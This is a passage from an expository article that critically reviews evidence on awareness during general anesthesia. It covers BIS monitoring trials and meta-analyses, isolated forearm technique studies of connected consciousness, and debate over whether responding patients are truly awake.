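| BAG-RECALL (2011) | High risk | Gas alarms, 0.7–1.3 MAC | 7 of 2,861 | 2 of 2,852 | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.38) |
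| Michigan (2012) | Unselected | Gas alerts below 0.5 MAC | 8 of 9,460 | 11 of 9,376 | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Chinese trial (2011) | Intravenous anesthesia | Routine care, BIS screen covered | 4 of 2,919 | 15 of 2,309 | −0.51 (−0.87 to −0.16) |

### Why the results are compatible

B-Aware compared BIS monitoring with routine care, and B-Unaware compared it with anesthetic gas monitoring, so the second trial did not refute the first, although newspapers and some anesthesiologists treated it that way. Across the three trials of high-risk patients, the rate of awareness in the BIS groups was similar: 0.17 percent in B-Aware, 0.21 percent in B-Unaware and 0.24 percent in BAG-RECALL. In the control groups, it fell from 0.91 percent to 0.21 percent to 0.07 percent as the care they received improved.

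Many of the mistakes that cause awareness, such as an empty vaporizer or a dial that someone forgot to turn back up, lower the anesthetic concentration in the patient's breath. An alarm that sounds below 0.7 MAC detects this drop directly. The BIS catches some of the same mistakes later, once the brain has begun to respond. Michael Avidan, who led BAG-RECALL, said in WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness* that gas alarms were at least as effective as the BIS and that the BIS could lag by up to a minute.

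B-Aware's figures suggest that such an alarm could have helped its control patients. Among those who received a gas, the median concentration was 0.61 MAC, and a quarter of them averaged below 0.43. An alarm set at the later trials' limit of 0.7 MAC would have sounded for more than half of them. Some of those patients were also getting nitrous oxide or intravenous drugs, so a low gas reading did not always mean a low total dose. About 43 percent of the patients in B-Aware had intravenous anesthesia, for which a gas alarm would have been useless.

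Comparing control groups across trials gives weaker evidence than a randomized comparison, because the hospitals, years and mix of operations differed. The B-Unaware investigators had also chosen the topic because they cared about it, and staff who know that someone is counting cases of awareness may take more care with every patient. A single trial with three groups would have been ideal.

In the Michigan study, technical faults left 3,384 patients in the BIS group without usable readings, so their anesthesiologists got no alerts of either kind. Definite or possible awareness was 4.7 times as common in these patients as in those whose BIS alerts worked, with a confidence interval from 1.7 to 13.1. The investigators made this comparison after the fact, and the faults may not have been random, but the result is consistent with the difference between B-Aware and B-Unaware. BIS alerts seem to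 be better than no alerts and about as good as gas alerts.

The BIS could produce these trial results without measuring consciousness, because a monitor that only tracked the dose of drug reaching the brain would also prevent awareness better than routine care and about as well as a gas alarm.

### How a few patients decide a trial

BAG-RECALL enrolled about 6,000 people, but nine of them determined the result. If the two protocols were equally good, each case of awareness would be about as likely to turn up in one group as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2, in either direction, is then

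2 × (36 + 9 + 1) ÷ 512 = 0.18

The numbers in the bracket are the numbers of ways to get seven, eight and nine heads in nine tosses, and 512 is the number of possible sequences. A split like the one in BAG-RECALL would happen by chance in nearly one trial in five, so it does not show that the BIS is worse than a gas alarm.

It does not rule out that the BIS is better, either. Suppose that BIS monitoring really halves the risk compared with gas monitoring. Each case then has a one in three chance of falling in the BIS group. With nine cases in total, the trial would reach statistical significance only if the BIS group had one case or none, and the probability of that is

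(2/3)⁹ + 9 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁸ = 0.14

So a trial with 6,000 patients, and nine cases among them, would miss a halving of the risk six times out of seven.

When Avidan and colleagues also counted possible awareness, they found 19 cases in the BIS group and 8 in the gas group, a difference of 0.38 percentage points (0.03 to 0.74). That interval excludes zero, which makes it somewhat more plausible that BIS monitoring prevents awareness less well than gas monitoring. But possible awareness can include experiences other than awareness during surgery. In B-Aware, most of the unconfirmed reports were vivid dreams about something other than surgery, and others described things that may have happened in intensive care.

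B-Aware's positive result is fragile in the opposite direction. The p-value for 2 cases in the BIS group against 11 in the other group was 0.022, below the usual limit of 0.05. If one more patient in the BIS group had remembered something, the p-value would have been about 0.06, above the trial's threshold for significance. The investigators knew they would have few cases. They had calculated that they needed 12 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which is a very large effect to hope for.

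With so few cases, it also matters a great deal who interviews the patients and when. Two of the 11 aware patients in B-Aware's control group said they remembered nothing at the first two interviews, then described the operation at 30 days. One of them had heard people shouting and felt pain in his abdomen, could not move, and was terrified. A third patient in the group reported the sound of the saw cutting his breastbone at the first interview but not at the later two. If the investigators had held only the second interview, on the day after surgery, they would have missed all three.

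*Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall* (2013) measured this effect in a cohort of 18,847 patients. A structured interview about a month after surgery found 19 cases, or 0.1 percent. The hospital's routine quality checks on the day after surgery found about four, or 0.02 percent. A trial that relied on quality checks would have had very few cases to compare.

*Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* summarizes two recent trials with the same problem, though both tested benzodiazepine sedatives instead of monitors. B-Free (2025) compared hospital policies of using or avoiding benzodiazepines in heart surgery among 19,768 patients, none of whom spontaneously reported awareness. At the usual rate of 1 to 2 per 1,000, structured interviews would have found 20 to 40 cases, and heart patients have a higher rate than most. The count of zero probably reflects how the investigators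 looked for awareness more than what the patients experienced. The other trial, by Modaberi and colleagues (2026), found awareness in one of 28 patients in one group (3.6 percent) and three of 28 in the other (10.7 percent).

### Aware patients with normal readings

In B-Unaware, the BIS was above 60 in only one of the four definite cases of awareness, while the anesthetic gas was below 0.7 MAC in three. Gas monitoring would therefore have warned anesthesiologists about more of these patients than the BIS.

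Low gas readings were also common in patients who remembered nothing, so this is not clear evidence for the gas alarm. The average dose in the trial was about 0.8 MAC, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 MAC. If the doses followed a bell curve, roughly a third of patients would have averaged below 0.7 MAC. Three out of four is a higher rate, but with only four patients the difference could easily be due to chance.

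B-Aware recorded two cases of awareness in its BIS group. One man remembered a piece of cold metal in his mouth during an examination of his throat, when his BIS was between 79 and 82. The investigators argued that the monitor had not failed, because the anesthesiologist should have responded to the reading by stopping and giving more drug. The other patient heard voices and the sternal saw at the start of heart surgery, with a BIS between 55 and 59. The investigators suggested that keeping the BIS below 55 might prevent such cases, but called the idea speculative.

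The BIS did best in the Chinese trial. The investigators recovered the recorded BIS for 6 of their 19 awareness cases. In five, the index had stayed above 60 for between 19 and 106 minutes. In the sixth, it was steady and below 60 throughout. How often the index is high when patients are aware matters more than how rarely awareness occurs at low readings. The contrast with B-Unaware's one in four could come from the drugs, since the BIS fits propofol better than any other drug it was calibrated on. It could also come from chance or from the 13 cases with missing recordings.

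A high reading also poorly predicts whether a patient will remember anything. In *Reduction in the incidence of awareness using BIS monitoring*, the before-and-after study known as Safe-II, both monitored patients with recall had been awake during intubation, with a BIS above 60 for at least four minutes. But 19 percent of all monitored patients had an episode at least that long during induction of anesthesia, and 8 percent had one later in the operation, and nearly all of these patients remembered nothing. Some were probably unconscious, and others may have been awake and forgotten it.

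### Pooling the trials

The most complete review is *Bispectral index for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery in adults*, published in 2019 by Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. It covers 52 trials with 41,331 patients and analyzes the two kinds of control group separately.

Compared with monitoring clinical signs such as pulse and blood pressure, BIS monitoring reduced awareness from 9 cases per 1,000 patients to 3 (odds ratio 0.36, range 0.21 to 0.60). Compared with end-tidal gas monitoring, the odds ratio was 1.13 (0.56 to 2.26), with about 1 case per 1,000 in both groups. The reviewers graded the evidence for both results as low-certainty.

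The reviewers calculated the second figure with the Peto method, which suits rare events. This involves calculating, for each trial, how many of the total cases would have fallen in the BIS group if they were spread in proportion to group size.

| Trial | Cases in BIS group | Expected cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Unaware | 2 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| BAG-RECALL | 7 | 4.51 | 2.49 |
| Michigan | 8 | 9.54 | −1.54 |
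| Total | 17 | 16.04 | 0.96 |

Dividing the total difference by its variance, which is close to a quarter of the number of cases (32 ÷ 4 = 8), gives the logarithm of the odds ratio:

ln(OR) = 0.96 ÷ 8 = 0.12, so OR = 1.13

Three trials with more than 26,000 patients found one extra case of awareness in the BIS groups. The two other trials in this comparison had no cases. The confidence interval runs from a near-halving of the odds to more than a doubling because it depends on the 32 cases rather than the 26,000 patients. The reviewers rightly describe this as "no evidence of a difference", which does not mean that the trials showed the two methods to be equivalent.

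The result against clinical signs is less certain than it looks. Of the 27 trials behind it, 22 had no cases of awareness in either group, and two large trials, B-Aware and the Chinese one, supply most of the information. When the reviewers kept only the trials with a sound method of randomization, the odds ratio moved to 0.60 and the interval (0.29 to 1.23) now included 1, meaning no effect. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gave a risk ratio of 0.32 with an interval that just reached 1, though the reviewers consider that model less suitable for rare events. The trials also could not hide the BIS from the anesthesiologists using it, so some of the benefit may have come from greater vigilance.

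An earlier Cochrane review, *Methods to prevent people waking during surgery and remembering surgical events*, current to 2016, combined the two kinds of control. It pooled nine trials of depth monitors against "standard clinical and electronic monitoring", a category that includes gas alarms. The odds ratio was 0.98 (0.59 to 1.62), as if the monitors had no effect. This average hides both the monitors' benefit over routine care and their tie with gas alarms.

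In 115 of the same review's 160 trials, nobody reported awareness, so those trials could not contribute to any comparison. The 2019 review lists another trial of the BIS against gas monitoring, then under way, with a planned enrollment of 2,000 patients. At a rate of one case of awareness per 1,000 patients, that trial would have about two cases.

### Intravenous anesthesia

Gas alarms cannot monitor propofol because it is given intravenously. The pump can only calculate the concentration from the patient's age and weight and the amount it has delivered. If the tube comes loose under the surgical drapes, the propofol leaks into the sheets while the pump keeps running and displays the intended concentration. If the patient is paralyzed, the only possible signs of the mistake are a rising pulse, rising blood pressure or a change in the EEG.

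So routine care is the realistic comparison under propofol, though it was too easy a test under gas. The Chinese trial found awareness in 0.14 percent of patients with a visible BIS and 0.65 percent with a covered screen, an odds ratio of 0.21 (0.07 to 0.63). The five patients whose BIS stayed above 60 for 19 minutes or longer show how a visible BIS could prevent awareness. Most of the trial's awareness cases were in the control group, where nobody could see the number. If the anesthesiologists had seen the high readings, they would probably have given more propofol.

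The 2019 Cochrane review rated the trial at high risk of bias, partly because its groups differ so much in size. Fair one-to-one randomization of 5,228 patients usually produces groups within about 150 patients of each other. The gap here is 610, which chance alone would practically never produce. Either the assignment went wrong or many more control patients than BIS patients dropped out of the analysis.

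If the control group was missing another 610 patients and none of them was aware, the control rate would fall from 0.65 to 0.51 percent. That is still well above 0.14 percent, and a split of 15 to 4 between groups of equal size would still be statistically significant (p = 0.02). The missing patients alone therefore can't easily explain the result. A deeper problem with the randomization could explain it if sicker patients ended up in the control group, because anesthesiologists give sick patients less drug.

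Across the ten trials of propofol in the Cochrane review, the odds ratio was 0.24 (0.10 to 0.60). The Chinese trial supplied about nine in ten of the patients, so this result adds little independent confirmation. The analysis omits B-Aware because its anesthesiologists chose the drugs themselves. More than 40 percent of B-Aware's patients had intravenous anesthesia, so it offers some extra support, though the published cases do not show which patients had propofol.

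Even so, the case for the BIS is strongest in propofol anesthesia. No cheaper alarm is available, the trial evidence tends to favor the BIS, and the index performed best with propofol during its calibration. This evidence fits the FDA's 2024 awareness claim, which is limited to propofol anesthesia, better than the broad claim of 2003. The findings on awake paralysis still apply, because patients having intravenous anesthesia often receive a neuromuscular blocker too, and an awake patient with a BIS of 55 looks the same to the anesthesiologist whichever anesthetic is used.

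### When a low number leads to a smaller dose

A depth monitor warns of light anesthesia and also influences how much drug patients get. If the BIS is 35, which is below the target range, the anesthesiologist turns the hypnotic down. Many clinicians regard this as the monitor's main benefit. *Postoperative recovery with bispectral index versus anesthetic concentration-guided protocols* describes the reasoning that the BIS speeds recovery by reducing excessive dosing.

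Anesthetists often have opportunities to cut the dose. About three quarters of the patients in B-Aware's BIS group had readings of 40 or less for at least five minutes. In BAG-RECALL, an alarm sounded whenever the BIS fell below 40. The gas group also had an upper alarm, set at 1.3 MAC, but patients who average 0.8 MAC seldom reach that level.

The measured reductions in dose are modest. Anesthesiologists in B-Aware who used target-controlled pumps set them to a median of 2.0 milligrams of propofol per liter with the BIS and 2.4 without it, a reduction of about a sixth. The median dose of midazolam at the start was 2 milligrams with the BIS and 2.5 without. The gas concentration was 0.57 MAC with the BIS and 0.61 without, a difference that could be due to chance. In B-Unaware, where both groups had a protocol, it was 0.81 MAC with the BIS and 0.82 without. In trials that compared the BIS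 with clinical signs, BIS patients opened their eyes 1.8 minutes earlier on average, according to the 2019 Cochrane review. In the Michigan study, BIS patients left the recovery room after a median of 95 minutes, compared with 98.

Anesthesiologists may give more of other drugs when they reduce the hypnotic. The Cochrane review cites one early trial in which patients with BIS guidance received more of a neuromuscular blocker and another in which they received more opioid. The reviewers suggest that anesthesiologists were keeping patients at a lighter level and using the other drugs to prevent movement and a rise in blood pressure. Patients treated this way receive less of the drug that keeps them unconscious, and the other drugs hide signs that they have regained consciousness.

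Frontal EEG monitoring could arguably increase connected consciousness. An index can read low for reasons other than unconsciousness, such as the loss of muscle activity or an EEG that simply gives low values. If the anesthesiologist responds by reducing the hypnotic, the patient comes closer to waking and may wake without remembering it.

The 1997 volunteer study suggests how large the gap between consciousness and memory could be. At a BIS of 40, almost none of the volunteers would still have answered a voice. At 60, about a quarter would have, but the study's memory curve implies that only about 3 percent would later have remembered the word or picture from the test. If a monitor led an anesthesiologist to raise a patient's BIS from 40 to 58, the patient might be much more likely to be conscious but hardly more likely to remember it, and all five trials would have counted such an operation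 as a success.

Average doses hardly differ between BIS monitoring and a gas protocol. A difference of 0.01 MAC is far too small to wake anyone, and B-Unaware's confidence interval rules out an average reduction of more than 0.04 MAC. This is good evidence against the claim that BIS monitoring makes anesthesia lighter overall, but weaker evidence about individual patients. If the BIS led anesthesiologists to cut the dose by 0.1 MAC for half of their patients and raise it by 0.1 MAC for the other half, the average would stay the same. Awareness depends on whether individual patients get too little for their own needs, and the argument against the index is that it sometimes leads anesthesiologists to reduce the dose for the wrong patients.

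Defenders can also point out that BIS patients in these trials were not lightly anesthetized. The average BIS in B-Aware was 44.5, and more than half of the monitored patients never had a reading above 60. On the volunteers' curve, about 2 percent of people would respond at that average level. Anesthesiologists evidently do not aim for the top of the range, perhaps because they worry more about awareness than about a slow recovery. That could change now that many of them use the EEG mainly to avoid overdose in older patients.

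Most anesthesiologists also give more hypnotic when the BIS climbs to 75 during an operation, and this must sometimes put a conscious patient back to sleep before she has formed a memory. The lower recall in B-Aware and the Chinese trial suggests that this happens, and it would reduce forgotten awareness as well as remembered awareness. But recall could also fall if staff caught only the longest or most painful episodes while short ones became more common.

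Two trials found less recall with the BIS than with routine care. It is plausible that BIS guidance also leads to more connected consciousness, but no trial has followed the steps from the monitor's reading to the patient's experience. This effect seems most likely when the patient is deeply paralyzed and has plenty of opioid, and the anesthesiologist is determined to keep the hypnotic dose low. To test for it, investigators would have to randomize patients to BIS or gas guidance and ask them during the operation whether they were awake.

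## Asking the patient during surgery: the isolated forearm technique

The large trials of depth monitors counted only patients who remembered being awake. The isolated forearm technique lets investigators test for consciousness during the operation by asking the patient to squeeze a hand. Schuller's awake volunteers used it to signal, but it is mainly used in surgical patients, where it detects connected consciousness far more often than interviews detect recall. Just after intubation (the insertion of the breathing tube), about 5 percent of patients in routine practice respond, and about 11 percent of young adults do. Only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of patients later remember being awake. The Royal College of Anaesthetists treats the technique as a depth monitor, alongside the processed EEG.

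### How the test works

The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* describes the steps of one international study. The investigators accept only patients who can follow the study's commands while awake. In the operating room, they put a blood pressure cuff around the forearm without an intravenous line, and the anesthesiologist gives the hypnotic as usual. The investigators inflate the cuff to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure in the arteries, before the neuromuscular blocker is given. The cuff keeps blood from entering the forearm, so the blocker paralyzes the rest of the body but does not reach the hand.

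Just before intubation, an investigator says the patient's name and asks her to squeeze his hand. This round takes less than 30 seconds. The anesthesiologist hears the result and may give more drug. A second round begins within 10 seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords and lasts up to two minutes. It includes harder commands, such as to squeeze twice if she is in pain. The investigators then stimulate a nerve to confirm that the hand can still move, because a patient who did not squeeze might have been unable to.

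The cuff also deprives the forearm of oxygen, so the investigators deflate it after 20 minutes. Blood then carries any blocker still in circulation into the hand. The investigators inflate the cuff again before giving another dose. They repeat the short round of commands at the incision and every 30 minutes, but only when they can reach the hand, so most of a long operation goes unobserved.

### Early studies and trials of the monitors

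The anesthesiologist M. E. Tunstall described the technique in 1977 as a way to detect wakefulness during cesarean sections. Women having a cesarean under general anesthesia often receive a light dose because the drugs reach the baby. In Tunstall's 1979 study, 23 of 32 women responded to a command. From the mid-1980s, I. F. Russell used the technique in a long series of studies of women having major gynecological surgery.

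Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018), in *Isolated forearm technique*, pooled 22 studies with 1,131 patients. The table gives results from some of these studies. All the studies in the table are Russell's except the first and the one from 2003.

| Year | Operation and main anesthetic | Depth monitor target | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Cesarean, gas | None | 23 of 32 |
| 1986 | Gynecological, gas | None | 11 of 25 |
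| 1986 | Gynecological, intravenous | None | 2 of 30 |
| 1993 | Gynecological, midazolam and alfentanil | None | 23 of 32 |
| 1997 | Gynecological, gas | None | 0 of 68 |
| 2003 | General surgery, intravenous | BIS 60–70 | 37 of 56 |
| 2006 | Gynecological, intravenous | Narcotrend stage C0 | 12 of 12 |
| 2013 | Gynecological, isoflurane | BIS 55–60 | 11 of 34 |
| 2013 | Gynecological, propofol | BIS 55–60 | 16 of 22 |

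Overall, 393 patients (35 percent) responded at some point, but this rate is a poor guide to ordinary surgery. Linassi's team rated 16 of the 34 drug regimens as light, and just over half of the patients who responded were women having cesareans. In one study of routine practice, only 12 of 260 patients responded, and excluding that study would raise the overall rate to 44 percent. Response rates ranged from zero to 100 percent, so the pooled rate depends mostly on which regimens investigators chose to test. Russell himself called the 1993 combination of midazolam and alfentanil "general amnesia" rather than general anesthesia. The 1997 result is more reassuring because it suggests that a sufficient dose of gas can prevent responses altogether.

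In the pooled results, 53 percent of patients responded during the main part of the operation when a monitor guided the dose, compared with 26 percent when it did not. Linassi and colleagues concluded that monitor guidance seems less likely to prevent connected consciousness, particularly with intravenous anesthesia.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only four studies, with 124 patients, used a monitor to guide the dose throughout the operation. The target in one was a BIS of 60 to 70, above the recommended range, and in two others it was the lightest part of that range. In Russell's isoflurane study, the median dose was only 0.3 MAC, well below the 0.5 MAC that many anesthesiologists treat as a minimum. No patients in the four studies received a sedative before surgery, which was associated with fewer responses in the meta-analysis. Nobody randomized patients to have a monitor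 or not. The comparison shows that many patients respond when anesthesiologists keep the index near 60, which is a good reason not to aim for 60, but it doesn't show what happens when they aim for 45.

Russell's two 2013 studies are more informative about the index. Both used the same BIS target and the same kind of surgery, but 32 percent of patients responded with isoflurane and 73 percent with propofol, the drug on which the BIS had performed best in the 1997 volunteers. The volunteers' curve predicts that 11 to 23 percent of people would respond to a voice at a BIS of 55 to 60. Russell's patients had more chances to respond, because he tested them repeatedly during surgery rather than once at each drug level, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

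A slightly lower BIS limit would not have solved the problem. The average BIS at the time of a response was 60 to 64 in the three BIS studies, but in Russell's studies a quarter of the readings were no higher than 50 with isoflurane and 52 with propofol. An anesthesiologist who saw one of those readings would have had no reason to suspect that the patient could answer.

### Responses in routine practice

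A team led by Robert Sanders tested 260 adults just after intubation to find out how often patients respond under ordinary care. They reported the results in *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017). The study's six sites were in the United States, New Zealand, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Medical Xpress (2016).

Twelve patients (4.6 percent) responded. The standard formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 7.9 percent. Five of the 12 squeezed a second time to signal pain. None of the 253 patients who answered questions after surgery remembered any of it.

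The responders were younger than the others, with a mean age of 39 against 51. A reported 50 percent of them had signs of sympathetic activation, the stress response that raises pulse and blood pressure, against 2.4 percent of nonresponders. If these percentages are right, half of the patients with such signs were conscious, and checking the pulse would have been a much better guide than the monitor. But the reported p-value is 0.03, and a difference that large in a group of this size would give a p-value of about 0.000002, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The signs may still be informative, since one of the studies in the meta-analysis found that systolic blood pressure, not the BIS, was associated with movement during intubation.

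Because younger patients had responded more often, the investigators ran a second study in people aged 18 to 40. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, reported that 37 of 338 patients (11 percent) responded. That matches the rate the University of Auckland gives for patients under 40 in the first study. A single subgroup finding can easily be a fluke, so this agreement makes the higher rate in young people much more credible.

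Thirteen percent of women responded (31 of 232), compared with 6 percent of men (6 of 106). After adjustment for other factors, women's odds of responding were 2.7 times men's, but the confidence interval is wide (1.1 to 7.6) because only six men responded. The University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (2022) adds that about half of the responders signaled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, though one patient clearly recalled the surgery.

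Both studies point to a common cause that anesthesiologists can address. Some give a single injection of hypnotic, then a blocker, and wait for the muscles to relax before inserting the tube. The hypnotic starts to wear off during the wait, and intubation is an intense stimulus. In the study of young adults, patients who received anesthetic continuously until intubation had less than half the odds of responding (odds ratio 0.43, 0.20 to 0.96). In the earlier study, among patients whose anesthetic was not purely intravenous, the odds were about 80 percent lower when the gas was started before intubation. Anesthesiologists chose who got what, so healthier patients may have received more drug, but the mechanism is simple and continuing the anesthetic until intubation costs little.

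The rates apply only to the minutes after intubation. They could be higher than the rate at a quiet moment later, when the gas has built up and nothing painful is happening. They could also understate how many patients are conscious at some point during surgery, because an operation involves other stimuli and the investigators tested only briefly. *General Anesthesia*, a 2019 review, describes the true incidence as a matter of debate. Sanders's team called its 4.6 percent a conservative estimate.

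### What a reading below 60 is worth

Some patients in the 2017 study had a depth monitor, so the results can be used to estimate how well the number separates patients who could answer from those who did not. After intubation, the mean reading was 52 (SD 16) in responders and 43 (SD 16) in the others. Most or all of the readings were probably BIS values. The published summary uses only the phrase "depth of anesthesia monitoring values", but the table of studies in the meta-analysis lists the BIS, with a target of 40 to 60, for patients who had a monitor.

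Suppose both sets of readings follow a bell curve. A value of 60 is half a standard deviation above the responders' mean, so 69 percent of responders would be below it. It is just over one standard deviation above the non-responders' mean, so 86 percent of them would be below it.

Now imagine 10,000 patients with the study's rate of response. About 462 would respond and 9,538 would not. Among patients with a reading below 60, there would be 319 responders and 8,165 others:

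319 ÷ (319 + 8,165) = 0.038

Before looking at the monitor, an anesthesiologist should put the patient's chance of being able to respond at 4.6 percent. A reading in the low, safe range reduces that only to 3.8 percent, because such readings are almost as common in responders as in other patients.

Lowering the limit catches more responders but sets off many more false alarms:

| Limit | Responders above it | Others above it | Chance of a response below the limit | Chance of a response above the limit |
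|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31% | 14% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 55% | 33% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| 40 | 77% | 57% | 2.5% | 6.1% |

An alarm set at 60 would miss more than two thirds of the responders. Set at 40, it would still miss nearly a quarter of them and would sound for more than half of the patients who did not respond.

The same distributions give a prediction probability (Pk) of 0.65, compared with 0.976 for propofol in the 1997 volunteers and 0.5 for guessing. The volunteers ranged from wide awake to deeply unconscious, while nearly all surgical patients are within a narrower range of doses. Some loss of accuracy was therefore inevitable, but a monitor used in surgery has to distinguish between patients within that narrower range.

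The estimate is rough because at most 12 responders had a reading, so the true gap between the two means could be far from 9 points. If it were 18 points, a patient with a reading below 60 would still have a 2.6 percent chance of responding.

Routine use also makes the monitor look worse than it is. When an anesthesiologist sees a reading of 75 before intubation, she usually gives more hypnotic, and the patient's reading then falls and the patient doesn't respond. The monitor has worked, but the calculation leaves this patient out because it includes only those who are still conscious after the staff have had a chance to act on the reading.

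### The dexmedetomidine trial

If patients respond because intubation rouses them, a drug that dampens arousal might help. Propofol and the anesthetic gases do little to suppress the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline and helps direct attention to outside events. *ConsCIOUS-3* (Sanders, Carayannis and colleagues, 2021) is a protocol for a pilot trial of adding dexmedetomidine, which does suppress the locus coeruleus, in patients aged 18 to 40.

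Patients were to receive dexmedetomidine or saline over five minutes, then the opioid remifentanil and a continuous infusion of propofol. The anesthesiologist would increase the propofol until the BIS was between 40 and 50, and intubate only after it had stayed there for a minute. The main outcome was the rise in the BIS after intubation, and hand squeezes were a secondary outcome.

*Noradrenergic suppression to reduce electroencephalographic arousal after intubation* (Kramer, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reported results for 51 patients. Dexmedetomidine did not detectably change the rise in the BIS. The difference between the groups was −1.1 points (interval −4.9 to 2.6), so a large benefit is unlikely. Only one patient, in the placebo group, responded to the commands, both before and after intubation.

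One response is too few to show whether dexmedetomidine prevents connected consciousness, but it is also fewer than expected. If 11 percent of young adults normally respond, the chance of seeing at most one response among 51 patients is about 2 percent. The most likely explanation is that both groups received continuous propofol and an opioid, with the BIS held at 40 to 50, which left no gap in which the hypnotic could wear off. This is some evidence for using the monitor with a low target, but the one response is evidence against relying on it, because the BIS was probably between 40 and 50 at the first squeeze if the staff followed the protocol.

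The monitor also affected the doses, because the anesthesiologists aimed for the same BIS in everyone. Just before intubation, the estimated propofol concentration was 1.84 micrograms per milliliter lower with dexmedetomidine than with placebo, a large reduction given that the infusion started with a target of 4. The trial therefore cannot show what dexmedetomidine would do when added to a full dose of propofol. It is also unclear whether the staff knew which drug each patient received. According to the protocol, the treating anesthesiologist would know, but the trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *ConsCIOUS-3* (2022), lists the people giving the treatment as blinded.

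### Reflex, detachment or consciousness

A squeeze on command is better evidence of consciousness than movement alone. Intubation provokes movement in lightly anesthetized patients, and an investigator who is holding the patient's hand and hoping for a squeeze may mistake a twitch for an answer. A spinal reflex could produce the twitch, but not a squeeze that depends on what the investigator said, because the spinal cord does not process language.

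Lennertz and colleagues tested this by also reading patients a nonsense statement. Thirteen patients squeezed after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words made no difference, each of these 17 patients would have been equally likely to fall in either group. By the same coin-toss calculation as for BAG-RECALL, the chance of a split at least this uneven is

2 × (1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380) ÷ 131,072 = 0.049

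The result is only just significant. About 20 of the 37 responders are in neither group, presumably because they squeezed after both. Some of them may have been moving at random. Others may have heard a voice, expected a command and squeezed without understanding the words, as a drowsy person might.

The control still gives a rough lower limit on how many patients followed the command. Four patients moved only after nonsense, so perhaps four of the 13 who moved only after the command also did so by chance. That leaves nine patients, or 2.7 percent of the total, even if every patient who squeezed after both was moving at random. This is more than ten times the rate of awareness with recall. The pain signals are also hard to explain as reflexes, because a patient has to understand a conditional instruction and squeeze the right number of times.

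The anesthesiologist Jaideep Pandit accepts that patients understand the commands but doubts that they are awake in the ordinary sense. In *Isolated forearm* (Pandit, 2013), he named a possible third state between consciousness and unconsciousness "dysanaesthesia". Patients in this state could respond to a command without being disturbed by the pain or the surgery, according to Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says*. Pandit cited a study of 34 patients in which a third had responded, and these figures match Russell's isoflurane study.

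His main argument is that patients with a free hand rarely use it unless someone asks them to. He would expect a person who woke fully during an operation to wave, grab or push. He later proposed a scale that runs from no response to a movement the patient starts herself to get the investigator's attention, with each step reflecting a different mental state. He also points out that about 1 patient in 500 reports awareness when an interviewer asks directly, usually without distress, while only about 1 in 15,000 reports it unprompted. If most awareness were like being awake on the operating table, he would expect far more complaints.

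The stillness has other explanations. People under light sedation often lie quietly until someone speaks to them, and nobody concludes from this that they aren't conscious. A surgical patient may assume that she is completely paralyzed, or may intend to move but forget a moment later because the drug has impaired her working memory. The instructions may also matter, since the investigators taught these patients to squeeze when asked. The gap between prompted and unprompted reports could arise because people don't volunteer things they think are unimportant or embarrassing, whatever the experience was like at the time.

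Around half of the responders in the two routine-practice studies signaled pain, which is evidence against the view that surgery does not disturb them. Pandit could reply that patients can notice pain without minding it, as some say they do after a dose of morphine. The command to squeeze twice for pain does not test whether the patient minds it. Investigators could ask the patient to squeeze if she wants more anesthetic, because a patient who was not bothered by the pain would have no particular reason to squeeze.

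Pandit has also tried the commands on patients who had no blocker. In *An observational study of the 'isolated forearm technique'*, Pandit (2015) put the response rate in paralyzed patients at about 32 percent and set out to observe unparalyzed patients who were breathing for themselves. In *Absence of Movement to Command With a Pseudo-"Isolated Forearm Technique"*, Pandit (2025) tried the commands again with a BIS monitor and, as the title indicates, saw no movement in response. If anesthetics normally caused a detached but responsive state, it should appear in unparalyzed patients too. Its absence fits a simpler explanation, that unparalyzed patients stir when the dose is too low and staff then give them more. But these patients also have different operations, and most have no breathing tube between their vocal cords.

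Dysanaesthesia could still describe some responders. Consciousness probably fades by degrees, and a patient who squeezes once and then stops may be much less conscious than one who answers every question. But the theory doesn't show that any particular responder is comfortable. A patient who hears a request, understands it and reports pain meets the definition of connected consciousness, and most people would believe her if she responded the same way in a hospital bed. Whether her pain matters if she later forgets it is a separate question.

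### What a missing response leaves open

The test is much better at showing consciousness than at ruling it out, because a patient may hear the command but be unable to act on it. Linassi and colleagues warn that false negatives can occur when the forearm is weak or the cuff is on the non-dominant arm. The Auckland protocol could allow the cuff to go on the non-dominant arm, because its list of steps specifies only the arm without an intravenous line, although its introduction describes a cuff on the dominant arm. Linassi's team suggests recording the EMG from both arms, which might detect an attempt to squeeze that is too weak to feel and would make the cuff unnecessary.

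Nerve stimulation shows that the hand can move but not that the patient can decide to move it. Like the sedation scores used to calibrate the BIS, the isolated forearm technique therefore cannot detect a conscious patient whom the drugs have left unable to respond. No other test available in the operating room could determine whether such a patient is conscious.

Suppose that only half of the conscious patients in the 2017 study managed to squeeze, and that those who did not had the same spread of BIS values as those who did. About 9.2 percent of all the patients would then have been conscious. By the same calculation as before, about 7.5 percent of patients with a reading below 60 would be conscious, or about one in 13, and half of those conscious patients would not have squeezed when asked.

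## What patients remember, and whether forgotten suffering counts

Patients who squeeze an investigator's hand during surgery almost never remember it, so most of what we know about being awake and paralyzed comes from the few who do remember. The largest study of their accounts is NAP5, a national audit by two British professional bodies for anesthetists, reported in *Accidental Awareness during General Anaesthesia in the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Pandit and Cook, 2014).

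### How the audit counted cases

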